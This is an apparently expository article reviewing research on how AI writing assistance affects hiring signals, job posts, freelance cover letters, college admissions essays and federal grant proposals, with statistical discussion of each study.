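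Jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to be hired, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 13%. Those who found work earned 10% more per hour, though this may partly reflect which of them got hired. The published version discloses that the platform funded two of the three researchers.

Two explanations could account for why better writing might help a candidate. In what the researchers call the clarity view, a well-written resume makes it easier for an employer to see what the person can do. In the signaling view, good writing is itself evidence of ability. If the signaling view is right, a tool that corrects everyone's mistakes hides who is able, and employers who hire based on the improved resumes should later find those hires disappointing.

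Employers on the platform rate workers privately when a contract ends, so the researchers could check whether employers were disappointed with the workers they hired. In a 2023 working-paper version, the average rating out of ten was 8.84 for workers who had the tool and 8.835 for those who didn't. The researchers take this as support for the clarity view. In their model, a good resume is no easier for productive workers to write than for others, but anyone who writes one reveals how productive they are. Making writing easier therefore gives employers more information. Spence's model predicts that employers learn less when writing is equally easy for everyone.

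The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which seems optimistic. If the tool only added hires, the extra ones made up about 7% of hires in the treated group. If employers had rated each of them a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.07 points. The 95% interval for that average is 8.74 to 8.94, which does not rule out such a drop.

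The experiment also can't show what would happen if every jobseeker had the tool. Some of the 8% advantage may have come from displacing other jobseekers, and that part would disappear if they all had it.

### Job posts that no longer show who is serious

Jobseekers have to judge from an employer's job post whether applying is worth their time. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, studied an experiment that offered a random group of first-time employers on an online labor market an AI-written draft of their job post. The employer described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the draft. About three quarters accepted the offer.

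Employers who got the offer were 19% more likely to publish a post and spent 44% less time writing it, but they made no more hires in total. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss per post, mainly in jobseekers' wasted time, was six times the value of the time employers saved.

The posts also became more alike. In *More, but Worse*, a 2024 draft of the study, Wiles and Horton used embedding similarity to measure how close each post was to all the others. The average rose from 0.753 to 0.767. Averages for individual posts ran from 0.67 to 0.81, so the increase covers about a tenth of the range. The median post grew from 56 words to 88, while the mean length hardly changed, because AI made short posts longer and long ones shorter. This is experimental evidence that drafting with the same model makes texts converge, although these were job posts, not applications. Some of the increase in similarity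 may come from the additional employers who posted only because it had become easy.

Before employers had the AI tool, a long, detailed post signaled that the employer had spent time on it and meant to hire. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, AI ended this link, and the posts on which employers spent the least time attracted more applicants. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee for the tool, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to discourage those with no real interest in hiring.

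MIT Sloan also reports that AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, and attributes this to both unserious employers and generic text. Unserious employers alone could account for the drop, because if posts rise by 19% and hires stay the same, hires per post fall by about 16%. The hiring figures therefore do not show that generic wording made matches worse for employers who would have posted anyway.

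### When help clarifies and when it hides

The experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* were designed to compare applications with the applicants' actual ability, which neither Wiles and colleagues nor Abbas Nejad and colleagues could do. A group of 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches in 2023, some in a field where they had experience and some in a field where they had none. They wrote each text unaided and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing, each read at least eight randomly chosen texts and estimated the chance that the writer was an expert. They knew which texts involved ChatGPT.

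The readers' errors were 4% to 9% larger for texts written with ChatGPT. That range comes from logarithmic measures. On the ordinary scale, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, so the readers did badly whether or not the writer had used ChatGPT. They seemed to notice that the texts had become less useful, since they said they would pay $39.37 for a background check or market research on a writer who had used ChatGPT and $37.27 for one who hadn't.

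The texts became more uniform. The variance of readers' quality ratings fell by about 9%, and the variance in reading difficulty fell by more than half. Neither measure shows whether people used the same phrases or ideas. The ChatGPT version always came second, so some of the change may come from a second try at the same text.

The theoretical model in the same paper gives a condition for AI help to make applications more informative. Suppose expertise and random noise both have a variance of 1. An unaided text then accounts for half of the variation in expertise. Now let AI add a boost with a variance of 2. If $c$ is the covariance between the boost and expertise, the share becomes

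$$\frac{(1+c)^2}{4+2c}.$$

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, $c$ is 0 and the share drops to a quarter. It returns to a half only when $c$ reaches about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Experts therefore have to gain much more from AI than others do for the share to recover to a half.

Overall, nonexperts gained slightly more than experts. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more, perhaps because they knew the English terms used in their field and could judge what ChatGPT gave them. For these writers, ChatGPT reduced readers' errors on one measure of accuracy but made no clear difference on the other. The chatbot was the same in both cases, which suggests that whether the clarity or the signaling view is right can vary even for a single tool.

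| | Wiles and colleagues | Abbas Nejad and colleagues | *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of experiment | 2021 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Help | corrections and suggested edits | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Text | profile of about 70 words | letter of about 430 words | cover letter or start-up pitch |
| Error rate without help | 8.0% | 2.8% | not reported |
| Effect on readability | easier to read | harder to read | harder to read |
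| Main outcome | 8% more hires | no detectable change in interviews | 4–9% larger errors in spotting experts |

The clarity view fits best where errors make a text harder to understand and its facts matter more than its style. The freelancers in the 2021 experiment wrote short profiles with many errors, and they mostly came from countries where English is not the main language. The tool left the content to them. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, which includes both labor-market experiments, Wiles draws a similar contrast between resumes that AI improved and job posts that it wrote in full.

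AI help is more likely to erase a signal when the evaluator is looking for something a chatbot can imitate, such as effort or familiarity with a field. Data from Freelancer.com, where the tool wrote whole cover letters, are consistent with this. Evaluators' awareness of AI use probably matters too. Employers in 2021 had little reason to suspect that software had improved a profile, but recruiters now assume that most applicants use a chatbot. The same corrections might therefore help a jobseeker less today, even if they made the resume equally clear.

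## Platform data on cover letters before and after AI writing tools

Employers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, spend their own money and find out whether the work gets done, whereas recruiters who grade letters in an experiment don't have to work with the person they pick. In April 2023 the site gave some of its workers a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event affected only some people, and researchers didn't choose which ones.

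An employer on the site describes a job, and workers reply with a price and a short letter. The site ranks the replies with an algorithm that relies mostly on workers' reputations and ignores what the letters say. The employer may start a private chat with a few applicants, then hires one of them or nobody. Workers who used the tool were therefore using a language model to write for a human reader.

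The jobs are small and hiring is fast. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Before ChatGPT, letters for the coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* averaged 89 words, and workers took about a minute and a half to read the post and reply. Employers filling a permanent position have more time and more to lose, so they may read letters differently.

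### Measuring tailoring

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the keywords that a letter shares with the job post. Each word in a text gets a weight, which is its frequency in that text multiplied by

$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_w},$$

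where $N$ is the number of texts in the whole collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 100,000 texts, a word that appears in 99 of them counts ten times as much as one that appears in half of them. The tailoring score is the cosine between the letter's list of weights and the post's, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The measure captures attention to the job, or at least to its vocabulary, but does not measure the quality of the prose. For example, one employer in the data wanted a horizontally scrolling section on a WordPress website. A letter from the AI tool that restated the request in detail scored 0.541. Another letter from the tool scored 0.354, barely more than the 0.339 for a worker's own letter that ended "Plz chat now bro!" A fluent letter that promised round-the-clock communication but never mentioned scrolling scored 0.001.

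Employers responded to tailoring before the tool arrived. An applicant whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored than another's for the same job was 17% more likely to be hired. The association was a little over half as strong among letters by the same worker, so part of the advantage probably came from other qualities of the workers who tailored more.

### Comparing workers with and without the tool

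Only workers on the site's Plus plan, which cost $8.95 a month, or a higher plan could use the tool. They differed from other workers from the start: in the weeks when they were active, they sent about 19 applications, compared with 2 for the others, and employers hired them for 1.3% of their applications, compared with 0.8%. Comparing the two groups after the launch would therefore mix the tool's effect with these differences, while comparing the same workers before and after would also capture everything else that changed in spring 2023.

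A difference-in-differences design combines the two comparisons. Suppose average tailoring rises from 0.12 to 0.16 among workers with access, and from 0.11 to 0.13 among workers without it. The rise of 0.02 among workers without access must have some other cause, so subtracting it from the rise of 0.04 among workers with access gives an estimated effect of 0.02. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption.

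OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, five weeks before the tool launched, which made that assumption harder to defend because workers who paid for a plan may have adopted GPT-4 sooner. Cui and colleagues therefore allowed for a gap between the groups after GPT-4's release and counted only the further gap that opened after the tool's launch. They had to assume that GPT-4's effect had stabilized by then. They also kept only workers who applied both before and after the launch and whose access never changed, which left 18,248 people.

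Access raised tailoring by 0.021, or 19% of its earlier average. Many workers with access seldom used the tool, and in this sample access led to its use in only about one letter in eight. If the tool affected only the letters written with it, its effect on those letters was about eight times as large, or 0.18. The first-month effect would remain statistically significant even if the groups' trends had diverged 38% more after the launch than they ever did before it.

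The effect on callbacks, meaning chats that an employer started, is much less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback by an estimated 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%. The estimate would be twice as large without the adjustment for GPT-4. However, a divergence in trends no bigger than those before the launch could account for the whole 0.38-point increase, and Cui and colleagues call the result suggestive. As with the resume help in 2021, some of the gain may have come at other workers' expense.

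Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most. Access to the tool raised the tailoring score by 0.032 for a worker one standard deviation below average in earlier tailoring, compared with about 0.010 for a worker one standard deviation above. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, since workers whose earlier letters were unusually well tailored would tend to score lower later anyway. The estimate does not account separately for how strong and weak writers without the tool changed over the same months. The study does not report whether weaker writers also gained more callbacks.

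### How a minority of letters changed the meaning of the rest

Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had about a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a callback. After the launch, that advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points. The association between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

The tool wrote only 16.8% of letters after its launch, but this could have such an effect because well-tailored letters had been scarce. Suppose 100 workers apply for a job and 30 of them are well suited to it. Twenty send tailored letters, and 12 of those 20 are well suited. A tailored letter then has a 60% chance of coming from a suitable worker, compared with 22.5% for any other letter. If the tool writes 17 of the 100 letters, for a random mix of workers, there are about 34 tailored letters instead of 20, and only 45% of them come from suitable workers. The chance for any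 other letter is still 22.5%, so the advantage of a tailored letter shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to about 22, or by 40%.

Employers who can't tell which letters came from the tool have to give less weight to all of them, including those that a worker wrote with care. The data partly fit this explanation. The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, but it fell by 70% for letters written with it, which suggests that employers recognized some of the tool's letters. Some of the letters in the first group may have been written with ChatGPT, since the site has no record of its use.

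This part of the study has no control group, because every employer on the site started receiving the new letters at the same time. The best evidence that the tool mattered is the timing, since employers' response to tailoring dropped in the first month after the launch and stayed lower. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch, compared with 28.5% among those without a recent hire. Cui and colleagues suggest that the recent hirers knew what applications used to look like. The reward for tailoring shrank at every level of tailoring, so more letters meeting a fixed standard cannot fully explain the fall.

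Employers relied more on reputation instead. The association between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarizes past work and reviews, rose by 22%, while employers' sensitivity to price hardly changed. Theory predicts this shift toward workers' past records, though the study did not measure what happened to newcomers. In the five months after the launch, the shares of jobs that led to a chat, a hire and finished work all stayed steady, as did pay.

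Tailoring was a modest signal even before the tool. It explained only about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks after the researchers controlled for the worker, month, price, reputation score and number of applicants. Callbacks are hard to predict on a site where a typical job attracts dozens of applications, but an employer on Freelancer.com who stopped reading letters for tailoring would still have lost little.

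### What a tailored letter was worth

To put a price on the signal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score cover letters against the job posts for 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The model scored each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details, and these counted double. The other four covered general matters such as clear English and relevant experience. A letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit on the five job-specific questions. The final scale runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a person's as two people's scores were to each other.

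The researchers then estimated how much a higher score and a lower price each improved a worker's chance of winning the job. The ratio of the two effects shows how many dollars of price an extra point is worth:

$$\text{value of one point}=\frac{\beta_{\text{score}}}{\lvert\beta_{\text{price}}\rvert}.$$

Before ChatGPT, a one-point higher score was worth about $9.20 (0.0967/0.0105). In spring and summer 2024 it was worth about $3.30 (0.0340/0.0103), a fall of 64%. Scores had also become more spread out, so a one-point difference was less unusual. The value of a standard deviation in score fell by 42%, from $25.67 to $14.85. Over the same period, the value of a standard deviation in reputation rose from $27.96 to $46.24, in line with the shift that Cui and colleagues found.

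Employers had good reason to care less. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker was 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating for each extra point on the scale. In 2024 there was no association, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out one larger than half a percentage point. Only hired workers get ratings, so neither figure describes applicants in general.

The time a worker spent on an application, however, predicted a five-star result almost as well in 2024 as before. Employers can't see that time, but they used to infer it from how well the letter was tailored, because longer work produced better tailoring. They can no longer do so, since among letters from the site's tool, those that took longest have lower tailoring scores. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted over three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute, but when a worker spent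 about three minutes longer on one, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Workers presumably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have won the job.

Crowding might also explain part of the fall in the letters' value. Average applications per job in the coding sample rose from 29 to 63, and an employer with twice as many letters may read each less carefully. Galdin and Silbert limited this problem by counting only letters that the employer probably saw. Cui and colleagues, whose data cover a much shorter period, saw no large rise in applications after the launch, so crowding is a poor explanation for the drop they found.

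### A simulated market without letters

The best-known figure in *Making Talk Cheap* is the estimate that, without informative letters, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This estimate comes from a simulation, whereas everything so far comes from what workers and employers actually did. Galdin and Silbert simulated the market, using a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, because AI may also have changed what workers can do and which jobs employers post, and a simulation can hold both fixed.

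In the model, as in Spence's, good letters take able workers less effort. A worker of ability $a$ who puts effort $e$ into a letter bears a cost of

$$C(e;a)=\frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}.$$

In the model, workers spend time on a cover letter until more effort is no longer worth it. If two workers have the same amount to gain from an extra minute but one spends twice as long, the researchers infer that this worker is more able. The researchers then removed the letters from the model and let employers choose by price, reputation, country and the application's arrival time.

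Able workers lose in the simulation for two reasons. Their other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers can hardly pick them out. They also tend to need higher pay to take a job (the correlation is 0.19), so they do worse when employers choose on price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and required pay get hired 24% less often. Employers end up about as well off as before, because the average winning price drops from $108 to $103. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market.

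The 19% figure depends on inferring a worker's ability from the time they spent on a letter. The link between time and five-star ratings supports that inference, but some workers might spend longer because they are more diligent or have more free time. The simulation also assumes that letters are worthless, although employers in 2024 still valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at $14.85. It also assumes that employers find no new way to learn about applicants. Galdin told Tuck School of Business that they could hold live interviews or tests for more valuable jobs, or hire someone for the first tenth of a job before committing to the rest. If employers did this, able workers would lose less than the simulation implies.

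### Two studies of one site

| | Cui and colleagues | *Making Talk Cheap* |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | web programming and internet marketing | coding, $30 to $250 |
| Months compared | January–April with April–September 2023 | January 2021–November 2022 with March–July 2024 |
| Measure of tailoring | shared keywords | nine questions answered by a language model |
| Observed fall in the weight on tailoring | 52% (callbacks) | 64% per point, 42% per standard deviation (hires) |
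| Simulated result | none | top fifth by ability hired 19% less often |

The two studies agree, but they are not independent. Both use Freelancer.com's records and the launch of the same tool, and Cui and colleagues took the idea of comparing letters with job posts from Galdin and Silbert. If something specific to the site caused the decline, such as how it ranks applicants or the style of its tool, both studies would show the same decline.

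The second study still adds evidence because its main figures cover different months and use a different measure. Together, the studies indicate that the decline doesn't depend on counting keywords and lasted at least into 2024. Galdin and Silbert also tracked the decline over time. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and was down to about 10% after the site launched its tool. The 52% figure probably understates the full change because it starts from early 2023, when the decline had already begun.

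Both studies measure how similar each letter is to the job post, not how similar applicants' letters are to each other. Letters that resemble the post don't necessarily resemble each other. Two letters could each score 0.54 on the keyword measure without sharing a single word, if they drew on different parts of the post's vocabulary. On a cosine measure, two letters are guaranteed some similarity to each other only when both score above about 0.71 against the post, and the average score in 2023 was around 0.15.

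Because scores became more spread out, Galdin and Silbert reject the idea that AI made all the letters "look the same". The wider spread shows only that letters now vary more in how well they fit the post. A thousand identical letters would also produce a wide spread of scores if they fit their posts to different degrees. The two letters from the tool in the WordPress example suggest that the wording has become more alike. Both contain the words "I understand that you need to add a horizontal scrolling section", and both thank the employer for their consideration. The two were hand-picked from millions, but the site's records include every letter workers sent for each job, so researchers with access could measure text convergence directly.

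## Comparing admissions essays and grant proposals before and after ChatGPT

The Freelancer.com studies did not measure how closely applicants' letters resemble each other. Researchers have examined this more directly for college essays, using several years of applications. The main study of research grants compares proposals with the projects an agency funded the year before.

### Varied words, similar ideas

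Many US colleges ask applicants for a personal statement, a short essay about themselves. *Impersonal Statements* (2025) began as a comparison of 83,160 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. A later version covers more than 160,000 essays and adds a controlled experiment. In both versions, the essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas.

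The researchers measured diversity of meaning in words, sentences and whole documents. An essay's words are diverse if their meanings are far apart, like "glacier" and "invoice", and its sentences are diverse if they express different ideas. An essay as a whole is distinct if it differs in meaning from other applicants' essays.

Word diversity is a property of a single essay, while distinctness depends on what everyone else wrote, so one can rise as the other falls. Imagine two students who draft these lines:

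- "I fix old bikes because I like old bikes. New bikes are boring."
- "We moved here and I don't like it. I like band, but I don't like it here."

A chatbot might revise them like this:

- "Restoring derelict bicycles taught me that patience turns setbacks into momentum."
- "Joining the marching band after an uprooting move taught me that dissonance can resolve into belonging."

The drafts are repetitive, but one student writes about having firm taste in bicycles and the other about being unhappy. The revised lines score better on word variety because neither repeats a word, but both students now write that they have learned to grow through difficulty.

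The pattern appeared across demographic groups but was stronger among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities. Perhaps their essays differed more from the typical essay to begin with, so they had more room to move toward it.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues tested the same hypothesis on personal statements by 372,793 applicants. The two studies are so similar in design that the larger one looks like an extension of the other, so counting it as an independent replication would be risky.

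A column in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes research that matches this larger study, including its experiments. Students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both uses of AI increased the variety of words but made the ideas less varied and the essays less distinct. Revised essays stayed more distinct than those AI wrote from scratch. The versions in these experiments differed only in the AI's involvement, unlike essays from different years.

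Essays written entirely by a model show how similar applications could become. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* describes a study that compared over 150,000 real admissions essays with more than 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. The human essays varied more in style. Telling a model to write as someone of a particular sex, race or region, or as the first in a family to attend college, made little difference, and the resulting essays were still more like the model's other essays than like those applicants wrote.

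Most real applicants fall somewhere in between, and many don't use AI at all, so the effect on a whole applicant pool can be small even if the effect on each AI-assisted essay is large. Suppose two unaided essays have an average similarity of 0.40, two AI-assisted ones 0.60, and a mixed pair 0.45. If a share $p$ of applicants use AI, the average similarity across all pairs is

$$0.40(1-p)^2+0.45\cdot 2p(1-p)+0.60\,p^2.$$

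The average similarity between essays is 0.424 when a fifth of applicants use AI and 0.475 when half do. Going from no users to a fifth adds 0.024, but going from four fifths to everyone adds 0.056, because pairs in which both essays are AI-assisted become common only when most people use AI. Essays from the first years after ChatGPT may therefore be less alike than later ones, if people keep using AI in the same way.

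### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Before-and-after comparisons group together everyone who applied after November 2022, whether or not they used AI. To compare heavier with lighter users, researchers need to know how much each applicant used AI, which applicants rarely disclose. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, encourages grant applicants to disclose AI use but doesn't require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

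Two large studies, one of college essays and one of grants, therefore estimate AI use from vocabulary. The researchers collect texts from before ChatGPT, have a language model produce comparable ones, and count how often each word appears in the two sets. They then treat new texts as a mixture,

$$D_\alpha=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q,$$

where $P$ describes the vocabulary of human sentences, $Q$ describes that of the model's sentences, and $\alpha$ is the share that comes from the model. The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed words most likely.

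Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of the model's. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in this year's proposals, the estimate of $\alpha$ from that word alone is 0.1, because the frequency has moved a tenth of the way from 1% to 11%. The real method combines the evidence from many words.

The method was designed for large collections of text, where chance differences between writers mostly cancel out. Both studies also apply it to single texts, where it is much less reliable, so the estimates are better suited to comparing groups than to judging any one applicant. In an abstract of twelve sentences, an $\alpha$ of 0.125 corresponds to a sentence and a half. A student who naturally writes "pivotal" gets a higher estimate, and a scientist who asks a chatbot for ideas but writes every sentence unaided may get zero.

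### College applicants with and without fee waivers

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective US university from the admission cycles that ended in 2020 through 2024. They identified lower-income applicants by their fee waivers, which the university grants for documented financial need. The deadline for the 2023 cycle came only a month after ChatGPT's release, so they counted only the 2024 cycle, with 17,654 applicants, as post-ChatGPT.

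Estimated AI use was flat until 2023 and then rose sharply. In the last cycle, the average $\alpha$ was 0.102 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.080 for those without. About 40% of each group showed no detectable use, but 22.7% of applicants with waivers were in the highest category ($\alpha$ above 0.13), compared with 18.7% of those without. This fits the idea that chatbots replace help that poorer students can't buy.

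The estimated levels of AI use are uncertain. They were already between 0.03 and 0.05 before ChatGPT, when true use must have been close to zero. The reference essays also came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, after these applicants had applied. Any AI they used must have been an earlier model, with a similar but not identical vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues also tracked word length, reading difficulty and several measures of vocabulary. In 2020, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and a simpler style than other applicants. By 2024, the two groups' averages were nearly equal. Admitted and rejected applicants, who had differed a little in 2020, also became hard to tell apart on these measures.

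This is a weaker kind of convergence than the one in *Impersonal Statements*, because it concerns only group averages, and word length is a poor measure of ideas. The gap between the groups had begun to close before ChatGPT, though it closed faster after 2023. Lee and colleagues mention coaching and standardized preparation materials as other possible causes.

They then examined how estimated AI use related to admission, counting a place on the waiting list as admission and controlling for grades, test scores, demographics, school type and honors. An $\alpha$ of 0.13 was associated with 11% lower odds of admission for applicants without fee waivers and 22% lower odds for those with them.

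The second figure is twice the first, but odds can mislead when groups start from different rates. In that cycle the university admitted or waitlisted 26.3% of applicants without waivers and 12.3% of those with them. The lower odds would reduce these rates to about 24.0% and 9.8%, respectively. Both groups lose between two and three percentage points, but this is a larger share of the poorer applicants' chances.

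The readers may have disliked the style of AI-assisted essays or doubted that the applicants had written them. Lee and colleagues favor this kind of explanation for the larger drop in odds among poorer applicants, because the difference remains after controlling for measurable features of style. In an exploratory analysis, poorer applicants' shorter essays accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of that difference.

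The data fit other explanations too. Applicants with weaker recommendations or less to write about may have relied more on chatbots, and the controls do not account for either factor. A dull essay written without AI may also contain the stock phrases that raise $\alpha$, and readers would mark it down for being dull. The link does not show that any particular applicant would have done better without AI.

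The admission gap between the groups grew from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14.0 in the last cycle. This is still weaker evidence about AI, since the groups had already diverged in 2022, probably because of pandemic-era policies that made test scores optional.

### Proposals that resemble last year's grants

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied proposals to NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together fund much of US academic research. Because the agencies publish only the grants they award, the researchers obtained confidential submissions, including rejected ones, from two large universities. These covered 2021 to 2025, with about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. They also studied the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards.

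The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the abstracts. To obtain GPT-3.5's vocabulary, they had it reduce abstracts from 2021 to bullet points and then expand them again. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the results were similar when they used Claude, Gemini and Llama or removed promotional words and technical terms related to AI.

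Estimated AI use stayed flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 at both agencies, though it was lower at NIH. Among grants starting from 2023 to 2025, the estimates had two peaks, one near zero and one at roughly 10% to 15% of sentences. Qian and colleagues interpret the peaks as two groups of scientists, those who hardly use AI for writing and those who use it substantially. The method may exaggerate the split because it can't return a share below zero, so it puts many light users at exactly zero along with people who didn't use AI at all.

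To measure distinctiveness, the researchers used SPECTER2, a model that produces embeddings of scientific texts. They calculated each abstract's average distance from all the grants that the same agency had funded in the previous year, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average similarity between an abstract $a$ and $n$ earlier grants $g_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a\cdot g_i=a\cdot\bar g,$$

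where $\bar g$ is the average of the earlier grants' embeddings. A proposal is therefore distinctive if it lies far from the center of last year's portfolio.

Distinctiveness in this sense differs from originality. A near copy of a funded project on an obscure beetle would count as distinctive because few other grants concern beetles, while a radical idea about a common cancer might not. Controlling for scientific field removes some of this problem, but fields as broad as biological sciences contain both crowded and obscure topics.

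The researchers converted the distances into percentiles within each agency and year. In all four datasets, abstracts with more AI involvement were less distinctive. Among NSF awards, abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI involvement ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th. Among NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points.

The drop is modest compared with the ordinary variation between projects. Without further controls, AI involvement and award size together explain about 3% of the variation in distinctiveness among NSF awards and 0.5% among NIH awards.

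Percentiles also can't show a change in the pool as a whole, because their average is about 50 every year, however similar the proposals become. *Impersonal Statements* compares essays from before and after ChatGPT, but this part of the grant study compares heavier and lighter users of AI within the same period. It shows that AI-assisted proposals lie closer to the center. The percentiles can't confirm the further inference that the agencies' portfolios have narrowed over time.

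### Whether the rewriting or the project makes the difference

When the researchers had AI rewrite existing abstracts while keeping the scientific content the same, the abstracts' positions in the embeddings barely changed, according to Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants*. If the drop came from the embeddings picking up a shared chatbot style, the rewriting should have moved the abstracts toward the center. The institute, where the researchers work, concludes that the convergence is "happening at the level of ideas".

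*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) found that models asked to revise human essays from 2021 significantly changed the meaning, even when told to correct only the grammar. In an accompanying study with people, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

The two findings may be compatible. An abstract about a protein is still about that protein after a chatbot edits it, but an argument can lose its conclusion. SPECTER2's output may also reflect a project's topic more than the strength of its claims. The rewriting test is good evidence that a change of style alone does not explain the drop, but weaker evidence that a chatbot leaves the rest of a proposal as the scientist intended.

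The test also doesn't show how the ideas became more conventional. A chatbot may have suggested them or steered a scientist from an unusual aim toward a familiar one. Or the scientist may have planned a conventional project and used a chatbot only to write it up. Rewriting an old abstract can't distinguish between these cases, because the project already exists when the test begins.

Qian and colleagues address part of this selection problem by comparing proposals by the same scientist. If AI use were linked to distinctiveness only because conventional scientists were more likely to use AI, the link should shrink in this comparison. It hardly changed at NSF and grew at NIH, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

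But one scientist can have both bold and routine projects. A scientist might spend several months writing an ambitious new proposal unaided, then use a chatbot to put together a renewal of an existing grant the week before the deadline. The renewal would resemble funded work because it continues funded work. The comparison within scientists controls for the amount of money, the starting year, the field and the investigator, but not for whether a proposal is a renewal. If scientists tend to use AI for renewals and other safe projects, it would show a drop in distinctiveness even if AI did not influence anyone's ideas.

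Generic writing could also produce some of the link, since AI use and distinctiveness are both estimated from the same abstract. If a scientist writes one abstract in stock phrases without AI, it may still get a high $\alpha$ and a central position. Running the same analysis on abstracts from before ChatGPT would show how large this effect is, because any link there could not come from AI.

### Funding and later publications

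At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement, but only when the researchers compared proposals by the same scientist. They found no significant difference at NSF.

The following table shows the change associated with a 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, roughly the gap between low and high AI involvement. The figures are calculated from the coefficients that Qian and colleagues report, and both columns control for year, field and amount. A † marks statistical significance.

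| Outcome | Without comparing scientists with themselves | Comparing each scientist's own grants |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness, NSF awards | −3.7 percentiles † | −3.6 percentiles † |
| Distinctiveness, NIH awards | −3.5 percentiles † | −4.7 percentiles † |
| Chance of funding, NSF | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| Chance of funding, NIH | +1.2 points | +3.8 points † |
| Publications, NSF awards | +2.8% † | −0.5% |
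| Publications, NIH awards | −0.7% | +5.6% † |

The two columns show similar results for distinctiveness but different results for funding and publications. One explanation for the NIH results is that scientists who rely heavily on AI are less successful on average for other reasons, which hides an advantage each of them gets from using it. If so, the second column is closer to the truth.

The NIH advantage also rests on an unusual way of counting. The 1,783 NIH proposals with a known outcome become 5,632 rows of data in the second column, apparently because a proposal appears once for each of its investigators and fields. A proposal by a large team therefore counts more than one by a single scientist. One of the universities supplied only the names of lead investigators, so the other university's teams have more influence. The reported uncertainty accounts for links between rows for the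 same investigator, but not between rows for team members who share a funding decision, so the advantage is probably less certain than reported.

The difference in funding results between the agencies is also uncertain. For the same 0.2 rise in $\alpha$, the 95% interval at NSF runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points, which includes the NIH estimate. The study has too few NSF proposals to show that reviewers at the two agencies respond differently.

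The two agencies differ more clearly in publications. NIH awards with high AI involvement led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two than awards with low involvement, while NSF awards showed no such link. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the differences between the agencies persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research, so the mix of subjects each agency funds does not explain them. NSF projects may take longer to produce papers, and they often result in software, data or training instead.

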